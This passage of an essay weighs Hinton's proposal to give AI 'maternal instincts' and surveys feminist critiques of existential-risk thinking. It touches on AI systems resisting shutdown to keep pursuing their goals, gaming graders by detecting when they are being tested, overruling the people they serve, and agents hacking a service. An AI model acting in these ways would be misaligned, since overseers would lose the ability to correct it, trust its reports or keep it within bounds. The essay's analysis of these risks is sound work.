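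Hinton more or less accepts this. He prefers mothers to assistants because "you can't fire your mother". A world run by machines that nobody can dismiss would count as an AI takeover unless people had agreed to it. His proposal is better understood as a way for people to survive losing control of AI than as a way to prevent that loss.

Motherhood is also not the only relationship of this kind. A man with dementia may depend on a daughter who understands his affairs far better than he does, and a patient under anesthetic depends on a surgeon. These people are safe partly because someone cares about them and partly because hospitals, courts and relatives are watching. Mothers are watched too, and Hinton mentioned at Ai4 the social pressure on them to look after their babies. But he proposes to build only the instinct into machines, and the pressure may do more to keep babies safe than he allows.

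The comparison also fits badly with Russell's remedy for the robot that disables its off switch. His robot lets a person switch it off because the person may know something about human values that it doesn't. A mother driving on a highway has no such reason to let her toddler turn off the engine. The more a machine regards people as babies, the less evidence about human values it will find in their attempts to stop it. It will also have a new reason to keep running, since it cannot look after anyone once it is switched off. Maternal care would therefore leave the subgoals of survival and control in place, though if everything went well, the machine would pursue them for people's benefit.

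### Why parents care, and when they stop

A gene that inclines a mother to feed and protect her young can spread because the children she saves often carry copies of it. Each child has a one-in-two chance of inheriting any particular rare gene she carries. But care takes food and time that she could spend on other offspring, and it exposes her to dangers that could prevent her from having more. Natural selection favors care only when it leaves more descendants than the alternatives. In many species it doesn't, and most fish leave their eggs after laying them.

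The biologist Robert Trivers worked out an awkward consequence in "Parent-Offspring Conflict" (1974). Suppose a mother could go on nursing her child for another few months. The extra milk would bring the child a benefit of 3, measured in reproductive success, but would delay her next pregnancy and cost her future children 4. If they will have the same father, the sums are:

- For the mother, who is related by 1/2 to every child she has, the result of continuing is (1/2 × 3) − (1/2 × 4) = −1/2.
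- For the child, which is related by 1 to itself and by 1/2 to a full sibling, the result is (1 × 3) − (1/2 × 4) = +1.

Selection therefore favors mothers who stop at this point and children who demand more. The child counts the cost of 4 to its siblings as 2, because it shares only half their genes. Mother and child disagree whenever the cost is between one and two times the benefit, here between 3 and 6. Above 6, even the child does better if the mother stops. If the later children will have a different father, the child shares only a quarter of their genes and counts the cost as 1, so the range of disagreement is wider. Trivers used the theory to explain why young mammals fight so hard against weaning.

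The theory explains which inclinations spread and does not require mothers to make these calculations. An adoptive parent can still love a child who shares none of her recent ancestry. But the theory contradicts Hinton's claim that maternal care is unconditional, because selection shaped that care to stop when it no longer helped the mother's genes spread.

A machine has no genes, so it lacks the evolutionary reasons a mother has to start or stop caring. In principle, engineers could give it a more dependable concern for people than mothers evolved to have for their children. The biology therefore doesn't undermine Hinton's goal, but it weakens his evidence that the goal is achievable, because maternal care is not as dependable as the concern he wants AI to have.

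Part of Trivers's conflict would remain if the mother were an AI. An AI that cared equally about eight billion people would have to divide its attention and resources among them. Most people care more about themselves and their families than about strangers, so many would want more than their share, as the nursing child does. Even a perfectly fair AI mother would often have to refuse people's requests.

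### Mothers, fathers and others

The anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy has spent much of her career studying how real mothers differ from the ideal. In *Mother Nature* (1999) she argued that ambivalence is a normal part of motherhood in primates, including humans. A mother's commitment to a newborn depends on her health, her age, her food supply and above all how much help she can expect. Hrdy described how European parents, many of them desperately poor, left millions of infants at foundling homes, where a great many died. These mothers had the same hormones as any others but lacked support.

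If Hinton is looking for a natural model of care, mothers are the most familiar example, but he could as easily have chosen fathers or grandmothers. In *Mothers and Others* (2009), Hrdy argued that human children take so long to raise that ancestral mothers could not have done it alone. Grandmothers, fathers, aunts and older siblings helped, and babies evolved to attract the interest of them all. Her *Father Time* (2024) is about men, whose bodies also respond to infants. Lee Gettler and colleagues followed more than 600 men in the Philippines and found that testosterone fell steeply in those who became fathers, and was lowest in the fathers who spent the most time on child care. In Israel, Ruth Feldman's laboratory scanned the brains of gay men who were raising babies as the main caregivers, and found that activity in emotion-processing regions was similar to that of mothers.

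Mammals also differ in which young they care for. Emotion Researcher's *Brain Circuits for Parental Behavior and Love* explains that a mother rat is attracted to pups in general, while a ewe becomes attached to a particular lamb and will typically butt away a strange one that tries to suckle. An AI with a ewe's maternal instincts might be devoted to its owner, or to the citizens of one country, and hostile to everybody else. Hinton wants something closer to the rat's general care. According to The Decoder, he hopes for international cooperation on the problem, because every country wants AI that supports its people instead of replacing them. But a country could want that for its own people only, and an army might prefer an AI that is hostile to outsiders.

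Defenders of the proposal also appeal to biology. An essay on the website illuminem argues that the metaphor draws on "a deep biological reality" and that maternal behavior is more than kindness. The best argument of this kind is that mothers show protective motives can arise from physical processes. Natural selection has no foresight, yet it produced mothers who will go without sleep and run into danger for a smaller, weaker creature. Engineers, who do have foresight, might find another way to produce such motives. This is a fair reason to fund research on the question but a poor reason to expect success by any particular date, since selection took many millions of years and a very large number of failures.

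### Would the instinct survive a rewrite?

Hinton's answer to this question is one of the stronger parts of his case. He told Zhao that most mothers would never turn off their maternal instincts, even though life would be easier without them, because they know that the child would suffer. The reasoning is that an agent judges a proposed change to itself by the goals it has now. Offer a mother a pill that would make her indifferent to her baby, and she will picture a neglected baby and refuse. An AI that really cared about people would refuse to delete its concern for them for the same reason. (Southan, Ward and Semler's doubts about whether rationality requires agents to preserve their goals are less of a problem here, since the mother's refusal follows from her love of the child and needs no general rule.)

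The argument works only if the AI cares about the right thing. Hinton says that a mother cannot tolerate the sound of her baby crying. If she only wanted the sound to stop, she could wear earplugs instead of feeding the baby. Similarly, a company that rewards an AI for reducing complaints might get one that solves people's problems or one that makes complaining difficult. The two would behave alike until the second found a way to silence people. An engineer could test for the difference in a simulated nursing home, where the AI can either answer the residents' calls or disconnect the bell. This test would be useful, but a model that had only learned to get good grades would also pass if it detected signs that someone was checking.

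Another weakness is that an AI could lose its protective disposition by accident. The mother refuses the pill because she knows what it does, but a programmer who sincerely wants to improve her own software still introduces bugs. A system that rewrites itself thousands of times has thousands of chances to damage its concern for people without noticing. By October 2026 Hinton was publicly asking whether a protective disposition could last through such changes, though ten months earlier he had been fairly confident that it would.

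Hinton has claimed only that "most" AI mothers would stay maternal. Suppose there are 100 powerful systems and each has a 99 percent chance of keeping its concern for people. If their failures are independent, the chance that all of them keep it is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 percent, so at least one will probably lose it. Hinton says the other AI mothers will have to restrain that one, because people could not. That might work if 99 good systems faced one bad one. But AI companies run many copies of the same model, and a hidden flaw in that model would be present in every copy. The copies would then fail together, and there might be no good mothers left to restrain them.

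### Submission, dignity and partnership

LeCun appeared to agree with Hinton in a LinkedIn post quoted by TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital*. He called the proposal "a simplified version" of his own long-standing view, meaning his objective-driven AI, with its guardrails of submission to humans and empathy. He described these guardrails as the machine equivalent of instincts or drives in animals. Both men want engineers to deliberately build good motives into AI rather than hope they appear.

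Hinton and LeCun disagree about obedience, which is central to Hinton's argument. Hinton proposes maternal instincts because he thinks submission will fail, but submission is LeCun's first guardrail. LeCun's two guardrails, submission and empathy, can also conflict. If a man tells his AI assistant to cancel his heart medication because the pills make him tired, a submissive assistant cancels it, while an empathetic one argues with him or calls his doctor. If submission always takes priority, empathy matters only when the man has given no orders. If empathy can take priority, the assistant is a little like the mother Hinton proposes, and LeCun will have to explain when it may overrule the person it serves.

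According to The Decoder, LeCun also observed that parental instincts lead humans and many other animals to protect and befriend helpless or cute creatures of other species, including some they might otherwise eat. This supports Hinton's case, because concern for the weak can evidently extend well beyond the kin it evolved for, which is encouraging if people are to depend on machines that are not their kin. But this wider concern is unreliable, as when children bottle-feed lambs on farms that send the lambs to slaughter.

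Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who led the creation of the ImageNet collection of labeled pictures, disagreed with Hinton, an old friend. The day after his speech, she told CNN that his proposal was "the wrong way to frame it". Speaking "as a mother, as an educator and as an inventor", she called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency, and said that nobody should be asked to give up their dignity because a tool is powerful.

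Much of the disagreement between Hinton and Li is about what AI will be. Li calls it a tool, and it makes no sense to ask a tool for love. Hinton expects an agent that people will be unable to command, and if he is right, telling people to keep their agency won't help much. But even then, Li's objection would still apply to the kind of care the machines provide. A baby has little dignity to lose, because it has not yet formed plans, opinions or a way of life. Adults have all of these, and an AI that kept them fed, healthy and safe but ignored their plans would treat them badly.

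E. M. Forster imagined something like this in "The Machine Stops" (1909), in which people live alone in underground rooms while a machine supplies their food, music and conversation. They have become too feeble to live without it and die when it breaks down. A harsher example is VIKI, the AI in *I, Robot* that takes over out of concern for humanity's survival.

Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive and now runs the alignment company Softmax, also spoke at Ai4. He favored building collaborative relationships between people and AI over trying to instill human values in it. This avoids casting people as the AI's boss or the AI as their mother. But collaboration is easiest between parties who need each other, and Hinton fears that a much smarter machine will not need people for anything.

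### Can a machine without hormones care?

The philosopher Paul Thagard denies that AI can have maternal feelings, because human mothers' care depends on brain mechanisms and body chemistry, such as the hormone oxytocin, that computers lack. *Empathic Solutions to Artificial Intelligence Problems?* agrees but adds that the missing biochemistry is only part of the problem. It also objects to simulated emotions, partly because they are strategic, and suggests that an attentive AI is easier to imagine than a maternal one.

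Thagard is probably right about present systems, and he has a good objection to any company that advertises a loving chatbot. Hinton might not accept it, since he thinks people are badly mistaken about what subjective experience is. But the safety proposal does not require feelings, just as a smoke alarm can protect a sleeping family without caring about them. If an AI reliably acted to protect people, including in situations its makers had not foreseen, whether it felt anything would not affect anyone's survival.

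"Reliably" is the difficult word there because a parent, unlike a smoke alarm, has to cope with fevers, bullies and a thousand other things that no designer could list. Perhaps emotion sustains human care through all this, and a machine without emotion would have only habits copied from people who had it. That version of Thagard's objection is harder to answer. But hormones don't guarantee care either, as Hrdy's foundlings show, so settling the matter would take a record of what a system does when helping people means giving something up and nobody has told it to help.

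### The feminist objection

In an April column for the Irish site TechCentral, *AI's 'maternal instinct' reveals a narrow view of gender roles*, Boran (2026) called the proposal sexist, though not necessarily in intent. She argued that it tacitly assumes that care is feminine, that self-sacrifice comes naturally to women, and that mothers are responsible for whatever nobody else takes care of. She wrote that when a patriarchal society builds a dangerous system, its imagined solution is "to bolt a woman onto it". She also noted that critics regard maternal instinct itself as a cultural myth that poorly fits the varied reality of pregnancy and child care.

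Hrdy's work supports much of this. Mothers' bodies prepare them for care, but caring is not automatic for women, and men do it too. Talk of instinct also obscures the work involved. A mother who gets up at three in the morning may be exhausted and resentful but do it because she has decided to or because nobody else will. Calling this instinct gives her no credit for it and excuses the father from learning to care for the baby.

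These objections concern what the metaphor implies about women, and they would be just as strong if Hinton's plan worked perfectly. Boran separately objects that simulated caring does not guarantee how a system will behave when incentives change. That is true of any disposition that engineers have only observed in tests. She also writes that AI "doesn't need parents because it is technology", but Hinton wants the AI to be the parent.

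Boran's alternative is governance and accountability. She thinks the real division is one of power, and that companies with more women in them would still build systems to suit whoever pays. This is a sensible correction to the idea that femininity, in the staff or in the software, will make AI safe. But a regulator who required companies to prove that their most powerful systems were safe would still face the technical questions of what goals a safe system would have and how to tell whether a system has them.

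### Care without the mother

The psychologist Alison Gopnik offers a gender-neutral version of the idea. Her paper *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (Gopnik, 2026) uses three stories, one of them about a golem, to show what AI cannot yet do. But she has also written extensively about caregiving as a human ability that parents, grandparents, nurses and grown children all exercise. She contrasts care with a contract, in which two roughly equal parties exchange benefits. A carer has more power than the other person, gives more than they get back, and helps the other person pursue goals that may not be the carer's own.

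This last feature answers Li better than the image of a mother and baby does. In *The Gardener and the Carpenter* (2016), Gopnik contrasted "carpenter" parents, who try to build a child to a plan, with "gardener" parents, who provide good conditions and let the child grow into something they did not expect. An AI modeled on the gardener would protect people's ability to run their own lives as well as their health. Hinton may well want this too, since his slide refers to people realizing their potential, but a baby is a poor example because it has so little autonomy to respect yet. The daughter of the man with dementia is a better example, because she has to keep him safe while remembering that he was a carpenter for forty years, hates being fussed over, and would rather risk a fall than give up his workshop.

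Gopnik also writes that we love children because we care for them, more than the reverse. If that is right, attachment comes partly from practice, which a training process could probably imitate more easily than an instinct. This is only a suggestion, because people who practice caring already have brains that can become attached, and some grow tired rather than attached after years of it.

Replacing "maternal instincts" with "stable concern for human welfare" changes little in Hinton's proposal. He could still argue that submission will fail and that an agent that cares about people will not want to stop caring. But the new phrase doesn't imply that the stronger party will be in charge and will sometimes refuse requests out of concern for the person making them. A machine could have a stable concern for human welfare and still do as it is told. "Maternal" rules this out, but so would "parental",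 which does not imply that the work belongs to women.

The neutral phrase "human welfare" has the advantage that it soon prompts readers to ask who decides what is good for people, and whether people can appeal. Readers may not ask this about a mother, because people generally trust mothers to know. Overruling adults for their own good is called paternalism, usually as a criticism, and a maternal AI could be just as paternalistic as any other.

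Hinton told the Ai4 audience that it was not clear to him how to make such concern stable technically, only that researchers had to work on it. They would first need examples of good care, including examples of carers who rightly say no. They would also need graders who could distinguish a person who is better off from one who has stopped complaining, and tests in which neglecting people would be profitable and apparently safe. Mothers can supply some of the examples, as can fathers, nurses and teachers. Grading is harder because parents usually don't learn whether they did well until the child has grown up, whereas an engineer would need to know before releasing the machine.

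## What do feminist critics say about existential risk thinking?

Feminist critics say existential risk thinking overlooks slow harms to women, takes money and attention from people AI already hurts, inherits ideas from eugenics, and mistakes a masculine style of detachment for objectivity. Most of these criticisms are about which problems get resources and who helps decide. The critics could be right about both without weakening the case for takeover risk. Some critics also make claims about how machines will behave.

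### AI ethics and AI safety

The dispute follows a split between two research communities. People in AI ethics mostly study harms that existing systems do, such as biased hiring software, invasions of privacy and the exploitation of workers. People in AI safety study how to keep systems from behaving in ways nobody intended, and some of them worry about extinction. The philosopher Alice Crary draws the line more sharply. Crary (2026), in *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, describes AI safety as addressing only the risk from a "theoretical rogue AGI". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine that matches people in all or most kinds of thinking.)

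Women did much of the best-known work in AI ethics. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. The worst program misclassified about 35 percent of darker-skinned women, while none misclassified more than 1 percent of lighter-skinned men. Gebru left Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. When Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI takeover, an interviewer asked him about concerns like hers. He answered that they were not "as existentially serious" as machines outsmarting people and taking over. Crary quotes this remark as typical of the attitude she objects to. It is literally true, since biased software will not end the species, but it was a dismissive way to talk about colleagues who had raised the alarm before he did.

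Crary's definition of AI safety is too narrow for most of the published research. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and sorted them into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, which can make an ordinary program fail. The smallest dealt with undesirable behavior, including whether an agent would let people correct it. The method exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because the search term "robust" was bound to bring in many papers on noisy data, and the review left out most preprints and the online forums where people discuss takeover at length. Still, by most people's standards, a researcher who keeps a medical scanner from misreading a blurred image works in AI safety, even if she has no opinion about extinction.

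### Maternal deaths and the definition of catastrophe

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, and the chance from unaligned AI at one in ten. He counts only events that would destroy humanity's long-term potential. The World Health Organization estimates that about 260,000 women died in 2023 from causes related to pregnancy and childbirth. Deaths at that rate and men's violence against their wives could both continue for centuries without meeting Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe.

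If Ord's book is read as androcentric, this boundary reflects a choice about whose suffering is urgent. The choice favors the sudden, large-scale disasters that governments and armies, run mostly by men, have always planned for, over harms that fall mainly on women and seldom make news. On the same reading, Ord is wrong to list nuclear war, engineered diseases and AI as separate hazards, because all three come from institutions that men built around rivalry and secrecy.

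Feminist critics' main example is the security dilemma. A country builds missiles to protect itself. Its neighbor cannot tell whether the missiles are for defense or attack, so it builds some too, and both countries end up less safe. Feminist scholars of international relations, such as J. Ann Tickner, argue that a masculine ideal of security through strength contributes a good deal to this outcome, and that it is not inevitable. AI companies that rush to release a model because a rival might release one first are in a similar position.

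The careful version of this criticism holds that institutions women had helped to found would have relied less on deterrence and more on cooperation. It does not assume that women are gentler than men. Women who led governments have started and fought wars, and appointing more women to the same institutions might change very little. The claim may be true, but we have no alternative history to test it against. The dilemma also seems to require only two parties who cannot verify each other's intentions, and they could be women as easily as men.

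Ord can fairly reply that leaving a harm out of the definition of existential risk does not imply that it is unimportant. The risks he does count also concern women, because extinction would kill every woman alive. Nor does he ignore rivalry, since he writes about "risk factors", such as tension between great powers, which make a catastrophe more likely without being one.

Slow harms lose their place in the ranking at a later step, when people add longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority. Bostrom calculated in 2013 that the Earth alone might support 10^16 future lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then save, on average:

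10^16 × 10^−8 = 10^8 lives

That is 100 million lives, or about 385 years of maternal deaths at the 2023 rate. Almost no harm to living people, women or men, can outweigh numbers like these.

But extinction risk matters even if only people alive today count. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that machines will kall all eight billion of them in the next hundred years. The expected loss is 80 million deaths, or 800,000 a year, about three times the number of women who die each year from maternal causes. If the chance is 0.1 percent, the expected loss is 80,000 a year, less than a third of maternal deaths. The expected loss equals maternal deaths when the chance is about a third of one percent. A feminist who cares only about living people therefore still has to decide how likely a takeover is, which depends on what machines would be motivated to do. She should also ask what the money would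 achieve, because doctors already know how to prevent most maternal deaths, while nobody is sure how to prevent a takeover.

Governments' definitions of risk have a similar gap. *The Gender Code* (Cupać, 2025) examined how international documents on AI treat gender. Many of them deal with risk by identifying separate and usually measurable harms. This works for an individual harm, such as a program that rejects a qualified woman for a job, but it can miss a systemic one, such as many programs that together keep women out of a profession. Amazon abandoned an experimental hiring tool that had learned from mostly male applicants' résumés and marked down résumés that mentioned women's organizations. The 2019 principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, mention gender once, and the two documents from the G7's Hiroshima process never mention it. UNESCO's 2021 recommendations devote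 a policy area to it.

Slow harms may also contribute to extinction. Kasirzadeh (Philosophical Studies, 2025) distinguishes a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover, from an "accumulative" one, in which AI gradually weakens economic and political institutions until a shock makes them collapse. If she is right, people who study disinformation or surveillance are already working on existential risk, even if they reject the term.

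### Attention and money

*AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024) begins with a Buddhist story about a hare that is hit on the head by a falling fruit, concludes that the world is ending, and starts a stampede that nearly takes all the animals into the sea. The five bioethicists do not deny that AI could cause extinction, but they object to treating that risk in isolation, because it is so dramatic that everything else looks trivial beside it. Jecker, Atuire and colleagues write in *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, "Why worry about algorithmic bias when we face a robot apocalypse?"

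These critics give examples of problems that get lost in the focus on existential risk. In a preliminary study, GPT-4 recommended different diagnoses and treatments depending on a patient's race or gender. About 90 percent of people in Mozambique have no internet access, so the average household there produces none of the data that AI systems learn from, and companies are unlikely to build systems with it in mind.

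They also ask who speaks for humanity. Technology executives lead much of the public discussion, although they profit from the product they are warning about. A 2019 review found 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI, none of them from Africa or South America. In 2022 Time magazine described the typical effective altruist as a white man in his twenties with a university degree. Jecker and colleagues think such a group will miss things that a more varied one would notice. They suggest drawing on other traditions, such as the southern African ethic of ubuntu, which gives more weight to family and community than utilitarianism does. In the shorter piece they also call for feminist insights into how AI oppresses people.

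Jecker and colleagues also make some weaker arguments. They say that discussions of AI extinction mostly leave out nuclear war, climate change and drug-resistant germs, but Ord's book has long sections on the first two. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, compares longtermists with feminists and abolitionists because those movements helped people not yet born. Jecker and colleagues reply that feminists and abolitionists were fighting the injustices of their own time, and that people who never come to exist are not wronged. This is a reasonable reply to someone who thinks we owe it to future people to create them, but it does not apply to a machine that kills everyone, because the people killed would be wronged.

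The complaint about attention combines several claims that need different evidence. One is that talk of extinction makes the public care less about present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, which they published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in April 2025. According to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, others read about present problems such as discrimination and misinformation, and others read about benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more afraid of catastrophe but not less concerned about present harms. Whichever headlines they had read, participants worried more about present harms than about extinction.

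This is good evidence that ordinary readers can worry about both. It does not show that governments and newspapers can attend to both, because a minister with time for one AI bill this year has to choose and a survey respondent does not. Reading a few headlines also could not reproduce the effect of reading them for several years. Researchers could test the claim about governments by comparing how much time legislators spent on discrimination by algorithms before and after extinction became a popular topic.

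Critics also argue that concern about existential risk draws money away from present problems. According to Jecker and colleagues, MacAskill, who defends longtermism, accepts that it favors moving resources away from present concerns such as global poverty. Crary reports that the cryptocurrency billionaire Vitalik Buterin gave $650 million in 2021 to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. Money spent on research into AI takeover cannot also pay for mosquito nets, but it is much less certain that it would otherwise have gone to mosquito nets or to a study of biased hiring software, since a donor who loses interest in extinction may keep the money. And because many safety researchers work on present systems, some safety spending helps the people the critics have in mind.

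The advocacy group AlgorithmWatch says it takes risks over every time span seriously, but that extreme positions about superintelligence get in the way of governing AI well (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp 2025, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*). It wants rules that hold companies accountable, which could help with both present and future risks. A company that has to explain why its program rejected a woman's loan application will need to keep records and run tests, and these would also be useful if the program began to do something worse.

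### Whose voices appear in British newspapers

*Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making* (Horváthová, 2025), a master's thesis at the London School of Economics, examined how British newspapers covered AI as an existential risk in the six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Horváthová found 423 articles in a database search and discarded those that mentioned the subject only incidentally, which left 196 from 33 newspapers. She then closely read five of these articles, from the Daily Mail, The Independent, The Guardian, The Times and The Herald in Scotland.

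She used critical discourse analysis, which studies how language supports or challenges power. For each article, she looked first at the wording, then at how journalists had assembled it and whom they quoted, and finally at the social structures around it. All the sources in the five articles were men from rich countries. Altman, Musk and Hinton came up often. One of the few women mentioned appeared because somebody had misused her picture. Only the Guardian article questioned the motives of the people giving the warnings.

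Horváthová also found that the articles hardly explained how AI might cause extinction. They typically quoted an influential person who said that it could, then moved on to jobs, China or the Scottish economy. A reader who learns only that famous men are frightened can't judge whether their fear is justified, and the same would be true if the articles quoted famous women.

Horváthová's five articles are enough to show how journalists can tell the story, but not how often they leave women out. She selected them for variety, stopped when further articles added no new themes, and did not count the men and women quoted in the other 191. She openly describes her politics as left-wing and herself as opposed to discussions of distant AI futures. She also mistakenly names Bostrom as the founder of the Future of Life Institute. He was not among its five founders, and the error bears on her subject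 because two of them were women, Viktoriya Krakovna and Meia Chita-Tegmark.

### Transhumanism and eugenics

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published the best-known criticism of the field's intellectual origins in 2024. They trace the widespread treatment of AGI as an obvious goal among companies to seven movements that they call TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Broadly, members of these movements hope that technology will carry humanity, or whatever replaces it, far beyond its present limits. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, presents the paper's thesis that the goal of building AGI is rooted in Anglo-American eugenics.

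Jaiswal (2025), in a summary also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, describes the paper's distinction between two waves of eugenics. In the first, governments and reformers tried to control who had children, in many places by sterilizing women against their will. In the second, enthusiasts looked to genetic technology to improve people. Transhumanism links the two waves. Globaia dates the word to 1957, when the biologist Julian Huxley used it for the idea that humanity could transcend itself. Two years later he became president of the British Eugenics Society.

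Crary writes that Bostrom, as a graduate student, joined an email list of Extropians, who were transhumanists with libertarian politics. He co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002. Ord and MacAskill later wrote popular books on longtermism that, she says, never mention transhumanism.

Treating this kind of history as proof that a prediction about machines is false would be the genetic fallacy. Marie Stopes, who opened Britain's first birth control clinic in 1921, was an enthusiastic eugenicist, and few feminists would give up contraception for that reason. But this history can help a critic find bad assumptions, and in this case there is one. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, points out that Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk includes a failure to reach technological maturity. A peaceful, fair and sustainable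 society that never advanced much further would therefore belong in the same category as a nuclear holocaust. Someone who does not share the transhumanists' hopes has no reason to accept this part of the definition, and can reject it while still counting human extinction as an existential risk.

In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, Crary (2023) finds other traces of this inheritance. Some prominent longtermists favor biological enhancement, which reminds her of twentieth-century eugenics. One of them, Nick Beckstead, argued in his doctoral thesis that saving a life in a rich country matters substantially more for humanity's future than saving one in a poor country, because people in rich countries are more innovative and productive. He later added a note denying that lives in rich countries are worth more in themselves. These are serious moral objections to what some longtermists have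 recommended, but they don't affect how a machine would behave.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan questions whether the label tells us anything useful about the people it covers. Crary's own talk gives a reason to doubt that it does. She describes Yudkowsky, one of the founders of Rationalism, as wanting to halt AI research and destroy rogue data centers from the air, while most of the technology executives she discusses want to build AGI as soon as they can. The label fits both sides of the most important disagreement in the field, so it does not help predict what the people it covers will do.

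Feminists also disagree about the transhumanist ideal. In *The Dialectic of Sex* (1970), Shulamith Firestone argued that pregnancy was at the root of women's oppression and that artificial reproduction could free them from it. The *Xenofeminist Manifesto* (2015) ends with the line "If nature is unjust, change nature!" Xenofeminists would probably share Gebru's anger about forced sterilization, but they would not regard a wish to redesign the human body as a warning sign.

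### Carol Cohn among the nuclear strategists

The complaint about style is modeled on research on people who planned for nuclear war. Cohn (1987) studied them from the inside in *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals*. At a summer program, she spent two weeks listening to men hold what she calls a "dispassionate discussion of nuclear war". She wondered how they could think that way, and stayed on at the university's center for defense technology to find out.

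Her answer was that the language made it possible. Cohn called it "technostrategic" and argued that it both reflects and shapes how strategists think. Some of it was sexual, and New Statesman's *The long history of nuclear dick-waving* (2018) repeats her examples of "penetration aids" and "more bang for the buck", along with her description of the summer course as "white men in ties discussing missile size". But duller terms, such as "collateral damage" for dead civilians, mattered more. As Cohn became fluent, she found that she could discuss whether missiles would survive an attack but had almost no way to discuss whether people would. The language had no word for peace, and the closest term was "strategic stability". When she spoke ordinary English, the men treated her as ignorant.

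In a second essay, "Wars, Wimps, and Women" (1993), Cohn explained how this related to gender. A physicist told her about modeling a nuclear attack with colleagues. When they changed an assumption, the number of immediate deaths fell from 36 million to 30 million. Everyone nodded and said that was great, only 30 million. He suddenly heard what they were saying and blurted out, "Only thirty million human beings killed instantly?" Nobody answered or even looked at him. "It was awful," he told her. "I felt like a woman." Concern for the victims was coded as feminine in that room, so a man who felt it had a reason to keep quiet. Cohn's explanation does not assume that men are naturally cold.

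Larkin (2025), in *The Rational World of Defense Intellectuals—Revisited*, finds the argument still relevant to nuclear policy. Critics also apply it to existential risk. Crary objects that longtermists ask whether climate change will cause extinction or will "only" kill billions of people, the same word that shocked the physicist. She traces the habit to the utilitarian ideal of judging from "the point of view of the universe". Two villages, for example, may be equally poor, one because of drought and the other because a company seized its land. Measured by well-being alone, they are in the same condition. An observer has to know the second village's history to see that it has suffered an injustice, and the detached view leaves that history out.

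Crary does not say that detachment is masculine, and she writes that her objections are "not at base" about the white men who founded longtermism. The gendered argument comes from feminist studies of science. Cupać explains that scholars in this field reject the "view from nowhere", the belief that science and technology are neutral. They argue that people who claim to see from nowhere usually see from the position of the men in charge. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) draws on this scholarship to argue that any definition of AGI involves a choice about which abilities count as intelligence, so AGI is not a purely technical subject.

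But feminists need detached counting too. The figure of 260,000 maternal deaths came from it, as did the error rates that Buolamwini and Gebru measured. A woman whom nobody in the room respects can use numbers to prove that she is right. The strategists' fault was to stop noticing people while they carefully counted missiles. Someone worried about that could ask for better counting as well as more feeling.

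Cohn's strategists were calmly planning for a nuclear war, and their calm appalled her. The comparison with them is also awkward because people who warn about extinction from AI may sound like the strategists when they multiply probabilities, but they want to prevent the catastrophe, as Cohn did. The AI developers who estimate a substantial chance that their work will kill everyone, and keep building, are much closer to the men she described.

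To check how far the comparison holds, a researcher could follow Cohn's method and spend a year in an AI company or a safety institute, learning the language and writing down which remarks people ignore. If colleagues found it easy to discuss how to build AGI safely but embarrassing to ask whether to build it, that would be a real parallel. She would also need to record who made each remark, to tell whether people ignore a question no matter who asks it or only when a woman does.

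### Feminists who take extinction seriously

Feminists have often treated extinction as their own issue. In November 1961, Women Strike for Peace drew about 50,000 American women to protests against nuclear weapons, and from 1981 women camped for years outside the Greenham Common air base in England, where the United States was to station nuclear missiles. Some of these women protested as mothers protecting their children. Other feminists disliked that language, for much the same reasons Boran dislikes Hinton's appeal to maternal instincts, but they did not conclude that nuclear war was a male fantasy.

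Critics with similar values also disagree about AI. Crary thinks that present movements for justice already do what longtermists promise, and that longtermists have no sound basis for prioritizing extinction. Jecker and colleagues share many of her complaints about effective altruism but want to "take seriously" the possibility that an autonomous system could wipe out humanity. Law, Syropoulos and Earp (2024) responded in the same journal with *Artificial Intelligence, Existential Risk and Equity*, which makes a case for "multigenerational bioethics" that would extend fairness to future people. Feminists have some reason to like this idea, because if harm to a woman in Mozambique should count as much as harm to anyone else, it is hard to see why harm to her great-granddaughter should count for less.

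### What the critics say about machines

Crary doubts that language models will ever set off runaway technological growth by improving themselves. She argues that this would require agency, which she defines as the ability to step back from an impulse and ask whether one should act on it. She sees no reason to expect language models to acquire this ability.

This idea of agency is much more demanding than the one in the argument for takeover risk. Tarsney requires only that agents have goals, beliefs, and a tendency to act on them. Three months after Crary's talk, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and they could do so whether or not they were able to step back from what they were doing. If Crary is right that such systems cannot ask themselves whether they should do something, that is not reassuring, because asking that question sometimes leads people to stop.

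Grba argues against Bostrom that software built to pursue one goal would not make domination its ultimate purpose, an objection Pinker might also raise. But Bostrom treats control only as a means to an end. Grba describes Russell's version of the argument more accurately, saying it involves no "intrinsic will to power".

Gebru and Torres also make an argument that would be more useful to an engineer and does not depend on anyone's intellectual ancestry. An engineer can test a system with a definite purpose against that purpose, as she would test a bridge by the load it has to carry. She cannot draw up a complete list of tests for a system that is supposed to do everything. Many people who worry about takeover would agree. The argument is no basis for predicting such a machine's goals, but it is a reason to distrust a company that says it has checked such a system.

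## Is caution about AI treated as feminine, and do women worry more?

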